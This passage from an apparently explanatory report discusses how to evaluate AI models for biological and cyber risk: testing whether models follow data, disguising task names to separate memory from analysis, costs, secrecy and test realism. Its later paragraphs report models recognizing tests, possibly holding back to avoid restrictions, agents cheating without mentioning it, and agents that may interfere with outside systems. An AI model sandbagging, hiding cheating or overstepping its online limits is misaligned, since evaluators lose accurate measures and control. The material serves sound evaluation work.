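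Three Claude models answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data. When the data changed to support a different answer, they gave that answer only 61% of the time. Zhang and Li also applied a stricter standard, which counted an answer as correct only if the agent also reacted when the data was removed and followed the data when it changed. By this standard, the average score fell from 95% to 41%.

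They also replaced the gene names with meaningless labels in ten of the tasks. When the models had no data, this cut their accuracy from 87% to 27%, which is close to guessing. When they had the data, their accuracy hardly changed, so they could do the analysis without the names. The models also followed the changed evidence 93% of the time, up from 58%. This is the clearest published case of a disguise separating knowledge from analysis in biology. The disguise worked because the data contained all the evidence needed for the answer.

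The low score of 41% may not justify a low risk rating. A good biologist might also keep to a well-established fact when a strange dataset contradicts it, although the models seldom mentioned a conflict. A model that can name the right gene without using any data could still give that information to a novice. The score is more relevant to tests of whether a model could discover something new, because a model can't recall a result that nobody has found yet.

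Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1 show why one approach won't suit every threshold. To assess whether the model could help with known biological weapons, Anthropic used long virology tasks and image-based questions that require specialist knowledge. Renaming the viruses and methods would remove much of what these tests measure. Writing new questions and keeping them private is a better precaution, because *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that test items resembling training data can make a model seem more capable than it is.

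To evaluate models for novel weapons risk, Anthropic used a task in which a model studies measurements of RNA sequences, predicts how other sequences will behave and designs better ones. It compared the model with a human baseline of 57 people who work on machine learning in biology. *Dyno Therapeutics* (2026), an outside summary of an earlier round of this test, states that the sequences are unpublished. The task is therefore already fresh, and a disguise would add nothing because the sequences have no familiar names to hide.

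An evaluation needs many novel targets, though. For *Claude accelerates protein design*, Anthropic added two novel proteins to a set that researchers had already studied extensively. Across 15 targets, the share of designs that worked ranged from 0% to 90%. With so much variation between targets, two novel ones can't show how much familiarity contributed to the results.

### Cost, secrecy and realism

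Four versions of 50 tasks, with ten runs each, require 2,000 runs per model. If each run could use 50 million tokens, the larger budget in AISI's cyber tests, the total could reach 100 billion tokens, which would cost $100,000 at an illustrative price of $1 per million. Preparing the tasks may cost more than running them. Zhang and Li built and checked every change by hand, which is one reason they covered only 22 problems, including four in genetics that they analysed separately.

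An evaluator can save money by running the original and fresh tasks first and disguising only those near the limit of the model's ability. But choosing tasks because the model has just solved them creates a false drop in its score. If the model has a 50% chance of solving each task and the evaluator keeps only the ones it solved, its score will fall from 100% to about 50% on the next run even if the tasks are unchanged. The evaluator therefore has to rerun the original versions alongside the disguised ones.

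When evaluators can't build a new task of equal difficulty, they can check the model's answers for signs of memorization. According to *Benchmark Contamination* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's methods, the company uses Claude to compare a model's code fixes with the published ones and estimate the probability that the model memorized each. Claude looks for copied code and distinctive comments, and ignores similarities that any competent programmer would produce. This takes less work than writing new tasks but can miss a remembered idea that the model expresses in new code.

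The new names have to stay secret, or later models may learn them, as may have happened with Mystery Blocksworld. For code, a program can generate new names for every run. Good re-themed stories take longer to write, so evaluators should publish the method and a few samples but not the full set. Outside evaluators who run tasks through a company's service reveal them to that company, and may need an agreement that it won't keep or train on them.

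A disguised task may also look so artificial that the model recognizes it as a test. Some models do recognize test material. DeepSeek V4 Pro called a CTF "well-known", and Gemini 3 Deep Think used the colour code of the ARC puzzles without being told it. Recognition could raise a score if the model is more willing to attack a server it takes for a toy, or lower it if the model holds back, perhaps because it expects a strong result to lead to restrictions. If random names look more artificial than a coherent story, part of the score gap between those two versions may come from this behaviour rather than a lack of ability.

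Evaluators can search the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested and compare how often they occur in each version. A lack of remarks proves little, since the agents AISI tested often cheated without mentioning it. Evaluators can check more directly by telling the model in half of the runs that it is taking a test. If this changes the score, recognizing the test probably affects performance. Realistic details can make the test harder to recognize, such as old files, ordinary network traffic and a target that contains more than the flaw and the flag.

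Cutting off the internet also makes a test less realistic. It stops agents from looking up answers, but a real attacker can read documentation and download tools. To compare the four versions fairly, an evaluator could give the agent saved copies of useful web pages that contain no solutions to the test. For the risk rating, the agent could then attempt the fresh tasks again with live internet access, because no one has published their solutions. This second run needs strict limits on what the agent can do online, since the agent may interfere with systems outside the test while looking for a way to succeed.
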